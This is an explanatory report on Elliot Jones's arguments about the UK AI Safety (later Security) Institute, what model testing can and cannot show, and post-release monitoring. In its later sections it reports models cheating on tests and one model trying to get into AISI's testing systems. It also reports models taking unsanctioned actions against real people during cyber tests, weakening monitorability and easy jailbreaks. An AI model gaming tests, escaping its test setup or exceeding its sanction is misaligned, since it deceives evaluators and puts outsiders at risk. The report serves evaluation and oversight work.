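# Elliot Jones on the UK AI Safety Institute and the limits of testing AI models

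## Who is Elliot Jones, and what was the UK AI Safety Institute set up to do?

Elliot Jones is a policy researcher and former senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body on data and AI. In 2023 and 2024 he argued that tests of AI models are useful but cannot show that a system is safe, and that they need to be combined with monitoring after release and guidance from regulators. His arguments apply most directly to the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the British government launched in November 2023 to test the most advanced AI models and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI relies on AI companies to let it test their models, because no law requires them to.

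### Jones's career and writings

According to his profile at the Ada Lovelace Institute, Jones came there from the think tank Demos, where he worked on online disinformation, advertising transparency and the Online Safety Bill. He was also a 2022 summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. At the Ada Lovelace Institute he led research on contact tracing apps, vaccine passports and the recommendation systems of public service media, and his listed work includes a piece on the failed algorithm for awarding A-level grades. Most of these tools had a single purpose and affected an identifiable group of people, so a researcher could look for their effects. That is much harder with foundation models, which are general-purpose systems. The AI Standards Hub says his later work focused on their evaluation and use, particularly in the public sector.

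Jones seems to have since joined the institute he used to write about. An aggregator site's copy of his social media profile lists a move to the AI Security Institute, which makes the move likely but not certain. His statements from 2023 and 2024 record what he thought as an outsider, and they are not evidence of his current views, let alone the government's.

The most important texts from those years differ in how far they can be taken as Jones's own views. "Keeping an eye on AI", which he wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute in July 2023, before AISI existed, is about how government could monitor AI. "Under the radar?", which he co-wrote in July 2024, examines how people evaluate foundation models. "Safety first?", from May 2024, sets out the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals for AISI and argues for legal powers. Jones is named in its acknowledgements but is not an author, so its recommendations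 are his employer's and can't be attributed to him without further evidence.

Jones recorded an interview with Kevin Frazier, a law professor, on 12 August 2024 for the podcast of the American publication Lawfare. It appeared on 30 August as *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024). Software produced the transcript, which contains errors such as "instant reporting" for "incident reporting", so the general meaning of an answer is more reliable than its exact wording.

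Jones also told Frazier how the team made "Under the radar?". Between January and March 2024 they interviewed people at model developers, outside auditors, in government and in universities. They also reviewed the academic literature during this time, with William Agnew as technical consultant. Many interviewees wanted to stay off the record, which probably made them franker but also means readers cannot check which companies a given remark describes. The project took about six months. Jones called the result a snapshot and thought parts of it were already out of date.

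### The vocabulary of testing

A foundation model is an AI model that can do many general tasks and on which other products are built, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Jones explained why these models are hard to test by contrasting them with narrow AI. A system that reads chest x-rays has a specific purpose, so a tester can check its results against that purpose, roughly as a car maker crash-tests a car. A foundation model can do hundreds or thousands of things, and other firms adapt it for finance, education or healthcare. Its developer does not really know who will use it or how, and cannot say much about why it produces a particular output.

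Jones used "evaluation" loosely, to mean any attempt to understand something about a model or its impact. That includes what the model can do and how it behaves, and may include its effects on jobs or energy costs. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation in which the tester asks the model a fixed set of questions, checks its answers against the right ones and gets a score that can be compared with other models' scores. Jones's example was questions from a school history exam. An evaluation can also be quite unstructured. For example, a tester might give an expert a system and see what they can do with it in ten hours.

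Red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults, is closer to that exploratory end. Jones mentioned OpenAI hiring tens or hundreds of specialists to do this. In a February statement of its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described experts who spend time with a model to test its capabilities and break its safeguards.

Some of the experts Jones interviewed used "audit" to mean the same as evaluation, some thought audits were a type of evaluation, and others thought evaluations were a type of audit. Jones preferred to keep the word for something as settled as a financial audit, where everyone knows beforehand what the auditors will check and what standards they will use. Such an audit may also cover the company's practices and staff as well as the model. By that definition, there was probably little auditing of foundation models in 2024, since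 AISI itself wrote that the field had "virtually no established standards of best practice".

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in government funding. On 1 and 2 November that year, Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the government used the occasion to turn the taskforce into a permanent institute. The new institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, kept the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capability, stayed elsewhere in the department.

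The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. At first, the institute was to develop and run evaluations of advanced systems, do basic research on AI safety, and help governments, companies, academics and the public share information voluntarily.

The early evaluations were to cover a wide field:

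- abilities that could help someone attack computer systems or acquire weapons
- effects on society, including discrimination, manipulation and harm to privacy
- the strength of the safeguards around a model
- loss of control, for instance through a system that deceives its operators or copies itself

The government's plan for studying AI's effects on society was close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. The government expected to do some of this work after release, using usage data and incident reports, and named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work it would build on. It also suggested that AISI might support a process for the public to report harms from AI systems in use. It called this approach "sociotechnical", which it defined as considering the technical and social sides of an issue and how they interact.

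The UK government also limited AISI's role from the start. It wrote in the founding paper that AISI was not a regulator, would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and would not aim to designate any system as "safe". It also acknowledged that there might be fundamental limits to how well evaluations can assess risk. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute repeated the point about "safe" and called itself "a secondary check" and "a supplementary layer of oversight". So Jones and the government agreed that passing a set of tests does not prove safety, and the government had taken that position before "Under the radar?" came out. The open question was what else a country needs if its tests cannot prove safety.

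The February statement also describes how AISI planned to test models. It would start with automated question sets, which are broad but shallow, and use the results to direct its red teams. It would run "human uplift" studies, which compare what a malicious person could do with a model against what they could do with existing tools such as a search engine. It would also test AI agents, systems that can plan and use tools with little supervision. In one early exercise, its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. This test, a benchmark in Jones's sense, is good evidence that the models' knowledge was growing, but it doesn't show whether anyone could do harm with that knowledge.

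AISI lacked the capacity to evaluate every new model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on how much computing power went into training and how widely available the model would be. It kept the details of its methods confidential so that companies could not prepare for the tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results. Jones approved of at least the confidentiality. He told Frazier that a company testing itself on a public benchmark has the answer sheet in front of it, and that tests a government builds for itself are much harder to game.

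### What the companies promised at Bletchley

Accounts differ over which companies were party to the Bletchley agreement on testing. The UK government's original document, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), wrote of nine companies in its *third progress report*, probably because he counted Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind as one. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* lists fewer still, but seems to be a selection of the better-known firms. Ten countries and the European Union were also party to the agreement. China was not, although it had joined the broader Bletchley Declaration on AI risk the day before.

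How much these companies promised is less clear, because the document is a chair's statement of what a session concluded, which is much weaker than a contract. In it, the participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. According to the statement, developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests, and governments have a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate the models, both before and after deployment.

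The governments, though, claimed that role for models "developed within their countries". On a strict reading, this gave Britain a claim on Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but little claim on OpenAI or Anthropic. The one exception was a clause preserving each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed in its country. The statement does not cover how much access a company should give, how long before release it should give it, or what should happen if a test finds something alarming.

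Ministers presented it as something firmer. In the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak said that AI companies should not be left to "mark their own homework" and announced "a historic agreement" to test models before and after release. Hogarth wrote three months later that the companies had agreed that governments should test their models before release, and that AISI had begun to do so. The leading companies had made a more specific promise earlier in 2023, when they pledged to give the taskforce "priority access". In the founding paper, the UK government wrote only that it would seek the same for the institute.

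AISI has depended on these voluntary commitments ever since. A company that held back a model would have broken no law. In August 2024 Jones still described British testing as dependent on companies choosing to share their models, and he could not tell which companies were doing so, apart from Anthropic, which had announced it.

### The renaming and the institute today

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the strains in AI governance, describes the institute's change of name in February 2025 as a shift from broad AI safety to narrower national security concerns that excluded the concerns of civil society. This view has some support. In one of its first published tests, AISI looked for social bias by asking a language model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when a teenager interested in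 French and history had affluent parents, but only 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent. The examples of research areas now on the AI Security Institute's website do not include bias or discrimination.

But that list includes human influence and societal resilience, as well as cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy, alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they do not). It is much broader than the government's 2023 definition of "AI security", which was protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption. The work has narrowed less than the new name suggests, at least on the technical side.

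The institute has grown from 23 technical researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff. It now has £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to the government's supercomputers. HM Treasury's October announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), added £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) also gave AISI a significant role in shaping such standards.

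Despite the institute's funding, it is unclear how much access it has to information about companies' models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies describe their safety practices but not how they train their models.

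The institute's legal position has not changed since 2023. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for Members of Parliament, says its main role is to test new models before and after release. Rough also notes that the government has not introduced the binding rules for leading developers that Labour promised in 2024. The institute cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say it relies on the companies' goodwill, which in autumn 2026 failed to secure early access for 17 days.

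The institute can advise, and its advice reaches the top of government. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. In the letter, AISI warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

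## What can testing a model show about its safety?

A test can show that a model is unsafe by finding a fault, but it cannot show that the model is safe. Jones and the British government both held this view in 2024. Jones explained his reasons most fully in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024). Later evidence mostly supports him, and models have since become harder to test in ways that got less attention at the time.

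### The evidence behind "Under the radar?"

Jones wrote the study with Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew, and Andrew Strait made substantive contributions. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funded it through BRAID, a British programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on responsible AI. Officials from AISI's parent government department commented on drafts.

The team interviewed 16 experts. Four worked for companies that develop foundation models, four worked for independent evaluators, and most of the other eight were academics. The interviews took place between January and April 2024 according to the study's summary, but between December 2023 and February 2024 according to its methodology chapter. Either way, they came before nearly all the test results that AISI has published.

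The team did not test any models itself, and its 16 interviews are enough to learn what can go wrong with tests, but not how often it does. Many interviewees build or study evaluations for a living, which gave them some reason to want more money for the field but much less reason to play down what tests can prove. Even so, 13 of the 16, including two of the four who worked for developers, agreed that evaluations can only indicate that a model is unsafe, not prove that it is safe.

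### Why passing proves less than failing

A red team that gets a model to give dangerous advice has found a fault, whatever the other tests show. If it fails, the model may be sound, or the team may not have found the right wording. People can ask a foundation model almost anything, so testers can try only a tiny share of the possible questions. An academic interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute study called this "an intractable problem", and another interviewee contrasted it with aviation, where the hazards are specific and easier to identify.

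The same is true of tests of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a task might still succeed with a better prompt, more tools or extra training. AISI uses all of these methods to bring out hidden abilities. But after about a year of testing, it acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the most that a determined user could get out of a model.

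The experts Jones and his co-authors interviewed disagreed about whether research could solve these problems. Six were pessimistic about ever defining meaningful tests and pass marks, at least outside a narrow use. Three, including one of the six, thought it was achievable with enough investment. Jones and his co-authors were confident that people could overcome many of the difficulties.

### How a good result can mislead

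The simplest way to get a misleading score is to train a model on the test. Developers train their models on text from the internet, where researchers also publish their benchmarks. A model that has seen the questions may repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Developers can train on a test by accident, and their training data is so large that they may be unable to rule this out. They can also do it deliberately. In the Ada Lovelace Institute study, Jones and his co-authors compared the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company admitted that 11 million of its vehicles had software for cheating on emissions tests.

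A company can also get a good result by choosing what to test and who tests it. If no one requires a particular set of tests, it can report the ones on which its model does well. Interviewees worried that companies might pick the outside evaluators they expected to be most lenient, or keep editorial control over what those evaluators published. The team also found that some risks had been neglected, with very few tests of whether people rely on models too much and none that focused on surveillance or censorship. A model could therefore have no recorded problems in these areas just because no one had tested for them.

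The results of even an honest test can depend on how the tester words the questions. Small changes to a prompt can change the answer considerably, so a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone rephrases it. A tester who tries only one wording may learn little about how the model responds to others.

Models and the products built on them can change after testing. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, can override a model's safety features, and a developer's customers can often do it themselves. The model is also only one part of the product. Companies add filters that block some requests and answers, and connect the model to tools such as search engines. A change to any of these can change how the product behaves.

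The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which acknowledges Jones's input, warned that this left AISI open to a "bait-and-switch". AISI might test one version of a model while companies built another into products used by billions of people. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer that shares a model a month before release will often keep adjusting it, sometimes in response to the test results.

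AISI's own practice suggests that the worry was reasonable. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. In its early lessons, AISI also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the version that the company will release, but it acknowledged that how similar a proxy needs to be was an open scientific question. A snapshot is probably a better guide to what the final model knows than to how well its safeguards work, since a company can change its filters without retraining the model. AISI suggested testing again after significant changes, such as a new tool or a major update, which would help if it had the time and access.

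### From a test score to a real danger

When Frazier asked whether tests could rule out mass casualties, as a bill in California would in effect have required developers to do, Jones replied that with current tests "we just don't know". His example was a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. A high score is a reason for concern. But to conclude from it that the model makes an attack more likely, one has to accept at least five further claims:

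1. The model answered correctly because it knows the subject, and not because it guessed or had seen the questions.
2. The released version would give a user this knowledge in a helpful form, despite its safeguards.
3. The user could carry out what the model described.
4. The user could not have done as well with a search engine or a textbook.
5. Enough people would try this, and get past the other obstacles, to make real harm more likely.

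Testers have reasonable ways to check the first two. They can write new questions that no model has seen, and a red team can find out what information people can get from the released version. The evidence that models can be helpful in practice has also grown since 2024. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the latest systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Such help goes well beyond answering multiple-choice questions, although a novice may still be unable to follow good advice.

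The third and fourth claims need human uplift studies, which compare the help people get from a model with the help they get from existing tools. These studies take a long time. The AI Security Institute also has to choose tasks that are not actually harmful, so even these studies measure a stand-in for the real danger. In 2024 Jones and his co-authors noted that existing tests of whether models help with weapons had found little added risk but were limited in scope.

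The fifth claim has the least evidence. Jones told Frazier that tests can establish whether a system has stored some knowledge. He said "I just don't think we have that knowledge at all" about whether someone could then use it to cause mass casualties. No one had the historical data to compare pre-release test results with what happened after release, which is one reason he wanted to combine testing with monitoring.

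AISI uses "risk modelling" to try to turn test results into assessments of risk, and considers it essential for that purpose. Its researchers map specific routes from a capability to a harm, then design tests for points along each route. This is better than inferring danger directly from a score because testers have to state their assumptions, but mapping how a harm could happen does not show how likely it is.

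### Three uses of evaluations

Jones thought tests could still be useful despite these problems, depending on what people wanted to use them for. He described three uses to Frazier, which he and his co-authors had ranked by readiness in their study.

Testing was most ready to be used for exploring risks, where it helps policymakers decide what to worry about. A bad result would be one piece of evidence among several and would not trigger any action on its own. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete all of one of its simulated multi-step attacks. These results give a government good reason to prepare, though they can't be used to predict how many real attacks there will be.

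The next was investigating a specific system. Jones imagined a regulator who wanted to know how ChatGPT, as it was in May 2024, would comment on CVs with different names. He thought testers were "already kind of there" with this sort of question, which resembles AISI's test of career advice for richer and poorer teenagers. Such a test works because the regulator has fixed the version, the use and the suspected harm in advance, which avoids many of the problems with general tests. The experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute study did not expect the results to meet the standard for legal evidence, but they thought a bad result could justify a closer look at a company's internal data.

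Testing was least ready to be used for approving models for release. "We are definitely not there," Jones told Frazier. To approve a model, a regulator has to rely on a pass, the result that proves least. The regulator also needs a pass mark, but interviewees could not say how a given score translates into risk, and the acceptable level of risk is a political question that testing cannot settle. The car, aircraft and medicine industries, by contrast, have built up evidence of how test results relate to real accidents and illnesses.

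Making release depend on a test would also give companies a stronger reason to train their models to pass it. A poor test could hold back a harmless model or let through a dangerous one. Regulators had not yet told developers and academics what they wanted tested. Jones said people in both groups would welcome such guidance, and that without it they would build whatever tests interested them most.

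Frazier raised the danger of "audit washing", in which a company uses a certificate to discourage further questions. Jones was "definitely concerned" about it. He said evaluations were necessary but could only be indicative for now, and that no one should treat passing a few tests as a "stamp of approval".

In its early lessons, the AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for its tests to certify that a system is safe. Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and reported "no confirmed instances" of it. That wording describes a pass accurately, but a company could easily shorten it to "safe" in an advertisement.

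### What researchers have found since

The largest review of benchmarks so far supports much of what Jones and his co-authors wrote. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a team of 42 researchers, including some from AISI, examined 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of the studies they reviewed used statistical methods to compare models, so some of the reported differences could be due to chance. About half of the benchmarks did not clearly define the abstract quality they were testing for, such as harmlessness or reasoning, and a high score is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell what was measured.

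The Oxford Internet Institute researchers also gave examples of how scores mislead. A model may do well on simple maths problems, then fail when someone changes the numbers or wording slightly. It may pass a medical exam, which tests only a small part of what a doctor does. A test can also make a model look worse than it is, for instance by marking down a correct answer because of its format. The review covers only benchmarks, so it does not show that red teaming or uplift studies have the same faults. The researchers considered the problems fixable and made eight recommendations, including clearer definitions and better statistics. This fits Jones's hope that testing could improve.

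By 2026 models themselves were cheating on tests, which may be harder to fix than the possible gaming by developers that worried Jones's interviewees. In one case the AI Security Institute (AISI) set up a cyber test wrongly, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into the institute's testing systems instead. A model that cheats successfully gets credit for an ability it may not have, so testers have to check how it reached an answer as well as whether the answer is right. AISI built a monitor to look for cheating but treats its count as a minimum because the monitor can miss cases.

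Tests can also reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody set out to measure. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how models in the institute's cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the tests, although no harm resulted.

Cheating and unsanctioned actions may also become harder to catch. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reported that its pre-release tests showed signs that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. The monitor is often another AI system, which reads the steps an agent takes and the reasoning it writes out. If the trend continues, testers may find it harder to tell whether a model got its result without cheating.

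### Tests that companies cannot see

Some of these weaknesses apply mainly to published benchmarks. AISI's own confidential tests are harder to game, and a company cannot choose only the ones on which its model does best. Jones called them "a really promising direction" in his interview with Frazier. The institute also writes down its methods and drafts the outline of its findings before it gets access to a model, which makes it harder for its researchers to change the test afterwards to get a neater result.

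AISI's tests have found faults in AI models. In May 2024 the institute published results for four models already available to the public. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* reported that all four were "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safety rules. Some gave harmful answers even when researchers were not trying to get them. By the time of its trends report, the AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

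The same tests showed that safeguards were improving. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's red team needed to find a general way round a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That figure compares two models released six months apart and covers only certain kinds of harmful request. Protection also still varied between companies. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, so AISI may deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to know how much the companies would have improved without it.

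Outside experts have found the results useful too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of fears that it could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. The Star reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States given access to test it. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

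Even if test questions are kept secret, they can be a poor guide to real danger, a model can cheat on them, and a company can change the model after the test. Secrecy also depends partly on the companies, because evaluators usually access a model through its developer's systems, where the developer could record the questions. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log them.

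Keeping tests secret also reduces public accountability, as Jones and his co-authors acknowledged in the Ada Lovelace Institute study. The Oxford-led team could find the flaws in 445 benchmarks because researchers had published those benchmarks, but the public cannot check the tests that AISI keeps secret.

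## Why test products in use and keep watching them after release?

Before a model is released, testers can examine it, but not most of the products that other firms will build on it or how people will use them. Jones therefore also wanted tests of particular products in the settings where people use them, and a steady flow of information about the effects of released systems. The case for both is strong for common, visible harms such as discrimination in hiring, but weaker for rare disasters. Britain has so far built only part of what he proposed.

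### One model, many products

A language model that sometimes invents facts is a nuisance to a novelist but dangerous when a nurse uses it to check a dose. Testing the model alone cannot show how dangerous it is, because that depends on whether the screen shows the nurse the source, whether she has time to read it, and whether her hospital requires a second check.

In their Ada Lovelace Institute study, Jones and his co-authors took a sociotechnical view of safety, in which the system being assessed includes the model's users, the tools connected to it, and the laws and norms around it. They contrasted AI with paracetamol, which is manufactured as millions of identical tablets with known uses. Each deployment of an AI system may be different, so a fault in one may be absent from another.

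Jones and his co-authors proposed context-specific evaluation, which tests a particular product in a particular use. One interviewee said this approach was already popular in aviation, nuclear energy and healthcare. It can catch faults that general tests miss. They cited research on a language model's prejudice against a dialect, which a test for openly racist statements might not detect. Someone testing a product with its actual users would be more likely to notice it.

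It is less clear who would run these tests. One academic thought that companies deploying a model in high-stakes settings should run them unless an earlier evaluation was close enough to their own use, which was often not the case. Other interviewees said that most of these companies focused on building their products, and some doubted that the companies would pay for evaluations.

Tests of the model itself are still necessary, and Jones and his co-authors wanted them alongside tests of products. Hundreds of products may depend on one model, and finding a shared fault once takes less work than finding it hundreds of times. A model that contains the information needed to make a weapon is also a concern in any product.

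### How to test a hiring tool

Jones gave Frazier only an outline of his test with different names on CVs, but a regulator could carry it out in five steps:

1. Fix the system. Record the version of the model and the filters and instructions around it, and finish before the company changes any of them.
2. Fix the task. Choose a real vacancy and the request a recruiter would make, such as a score out of ten or a decision on whether to shortlist.
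3. Write CVs of varying quality and copy each one, changing only the name. Use several names for each group of applicants, so that the result does not depend on one unusual name.
4. Submit every copy several times, each in a fresh session, because the same request can produce different answers.
5. Compare the results for copies of the same CV, and check whether the gap between groups is larger than the gap between names within a group.

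The last check matters because some variation is noise. Suppose the tool shortlists 60 of 100 CVs with one group's names and 50 with the other's. That gap means little if swapping names within a group also changes the total by about ten, but it is probably real if those swaps change the total by only one or two.

If a gap remains after this check, it is good evidence that names affect what this version does in this task, because the CVs are otherwise identical. It does not show that anyone missed out on a job. Recruiters may ignore the tool's advice or follow it without reading the CV, and a regulator would have to study them at work to find out. To learn whether the tool is more biased than the recruiters, the regulator would also have to give them the same CVs.

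Even if the regulator found no gap, the tool might still respond to other signs of an applicant's background, such as a school or a career break, or treat names differently for another job or after an update. If the regulator did find a gap, Jones suggested that the developer might be able to fix it by adding training data about under-represented groups. The regulator could then repeat the test to see whether this had worked.

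### Who decides what to test and how much risk to accept

A regulator can design a test like this only if it knows what it is worried about, so Jones wanted regulators to say what questions they needed answered. Without that guidance, tests can become standard for poor reasons. The Ada Lovelace Institute study gives the example of two benchmarks that OpenAI chose for its model GPT-3. Other developers adopted them for easy comparison, whether or not they measured what the public cared about. Jones and his co-authors advised officials to ask what an evaluation tests, who it is for and what action a given result would lead to. For the hiring tool, a regulator might say in advance how large a gap would start an investigation.

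Jones also wanted the people affected by these products to have a say. He told Frazier that his team had asked almost all its interviewees whether they involved affected communities in their evaluations, and "basically everyone said no". In the published study, the team cited 12 of the 16 interviewees for the finding that such involvement is rare. Independent evaluators said their clients had never asked for it. An employee of one developer thought larger companies were interested in it for public relations, but that their development teams were rarely aware of it.

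Jones wanted these people to join red teams and assess products before launch, and also to help decide which risks to test for and how much risk is acceptable. For a hiring tool, women and people from ethnic minorities might decide which kinds of unfair treatment matter most, how large a gap between groups they would tolerate, and whether software should rank applicants at all. Engineers can measure that gap, but they have no special authority to decide how much unfairness applicants should accept.

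Involving affected communities in testing is difficult to do well. It costs money, and one evaluator worried about treating participants as data points. Researchers cited in the study wanted companies to pay participants and let them stop a product they considered harmful. Another evaluator found it hard to identify an affected community when testing a general ability, such as cooperation. Participation is therefore easiest to organise for particular products. When a model might help someone make a weapon, almost everyone is at risk, and Jones and his co-authors thought only governments could legitimately set the limits.

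### Monitoring AI as governments monitor prices

Even a well-designed test goes out of date when the product changes. Jones had proposed continuous monitoring a year earlier in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which he wrote with contributions from three colleagues. He defined measurement as collecting information that reduces uncertainty. Monitoring means doing this continually and in a common format, so that officials can combine the results and see changes. A single run of the CV test is measurement, and it would become monitoring if the test were repeated every year on all the main hiring tools.

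Jones listed five kinds of information that a government could collect:

- what goes into AI systems, such as data, computing power and energy
- basic facts about a model, including its developer, size and cost
- how the developer tested and oversaw it
- its direct results, such as the number of users and recorded accidents
- its wider effects, including pollution, loss of privacy and the decline of users' own skills

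Jones wanted AI statistics to work like inflation statistics, which combine thousands of prices into a single estimate that governments and the public can use. The comparison is a good argument for spending public money on AI statistics, but harms are harder to add up than prices. No one can say how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one wrong dose of medicine. A separate figure for each kind of harm is more realistic, and Jones suggested public rankings of systems on particular qualities, such as fairness.

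Jones urged the government to start immediately with three small pilots: a public repository of harms and failures, including incidents known to regulators but not to the public; regular data on the use of computing power; and a request that developers tell the government before large training runs. Only the repository would record how products affect people. The other two would mainly give officials advance notice of more capable models, and Jones acknowledged that computing power might become a less reliable guide to capability as developers used it more efficiently.

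The repository would have built on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that relies on news stories and users' reports. Such a collection is more likely to record spectacular failures than small, common ones. Official reporting could reduce this problem, although organisations may still hide incidents for fear of penalties. People can also complain to an ombudsman. Jones cited a 2018 case where Sweden's equality ombudsman investigated how a state-owned bank's algorithm assessed the credit risk of people over 60, and the bank changed its rules.

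### How monitoring could improve testing

Jones hoped that monitoring would also show which tests are worth running. A government would record each model's test results before release and the harms that followed. Once it had records for enough models, it could see whether the ones with worrying results went on to cause more harm. It could then keep the tests that gave a useful warning, drop the others, and have some evidence for setting a pass mark.

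However, these records may make a good test look like a false alarm, because a worrying result may lead a company to strengthen its safeguards and prevent the harm. The government would therefore need to know what the company changed after the test. It would also need to know how many people used the product, since fifty complaints are much more alarming from a thousand users than from 50 million.

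Linking different kinds of data would help with the second problem. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, proposed combining three:

| Data | Who could supply it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Companies that host the models | Which industries and regions rely on them |
| Use of applications | Companies that build products on the models | What people use a product for, and which tools it has |
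| Incidents and effects | Users, regulators and surveys | What harm followed |

In recruitment, the first two might show that many employers were screening CVs with the same few systems. An applicant could then face the same bias at one employer after another, which would be hard to detect from scattered complaints.

The evidence that this would work comes from other industries. Stein and colleagues pointed out that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Transport accident investigations have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. These examples suggest that collecting reports is not enough unless someone has the money and authority to act on them.

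### What Britain has built so far

AISI now does some of this work. Its *Navigating the uncharted* describes a Societal Resilience team that monitors how people use advanced AI and gives the government assessments of the risks. The team started with four risks: reliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. It maps where people use AI, including uses that no one has approved, and studies who is most vulnerable. This is close to what Jones wanted in 2023, but AISI acknowledges that reliable data on how different sectors use advanced AI is lacking.

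AISI's research on AI agents shows what it can learn from public data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that connect agents to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A language model sorted them into tools for reading data, analysing it, and taking action, such as sending an email or making a payment. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of published tool packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

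Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because an agent may never use a tool that someone has downloaded. Stein had download data for only 42,498 of the tools, and the study leaves out companies' private tools. The shift towards action was large enough to be a convincing trend, but this doesn't mean that 65% of what agents do is taking action. The study did not measure harm, so it supplies some of the usage data that Stein and colleagues had called for but none of the incident data. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them.

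The tool monitor is part of a collaboration with the Bank of England that shows how AISI could support a sectoral regulator. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), rejected the parliamentary Treasury Committee's charge that the bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the bank was using scenario analysis and simulations to study the risks. These methods can help it prepare for a crisis that has not happened yet, but they can't replace records of what AI systems actually do.

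Incident reporting is the largest gap. The government has not introduced its promised binding rules for leading developers, and Britain seems to have no general duty to report harm from AI. Existing laws cover some cases. For example, companies must report certain leaks of personal data within 72 hours, and employers must report some workplace injuries. But a biased hiring tool might harm applicants without causing a data leak or an injury. The EU's AI Act includes requirements to monitor AI systems after release and report serious incidents.

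### Cost, secrecy and irreversible harm

Monitoring every AI product would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute paper notes that when Jones wrote in 2023, the budgets of Britain's major ombudsmen ranged from the low tens of millions of pounds to about £250 million. Stein and colleagues suggested that governments start by collecting public reports of harm, which costs little, and then consider compulsory reporting of major incidents. This seems sensible, since officials don't yet know which information will be most useful. Jones did not expect government to pay for all evaluations in the long term and wanted a market of certified outside evaluators. But Stein and colleagues warned that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

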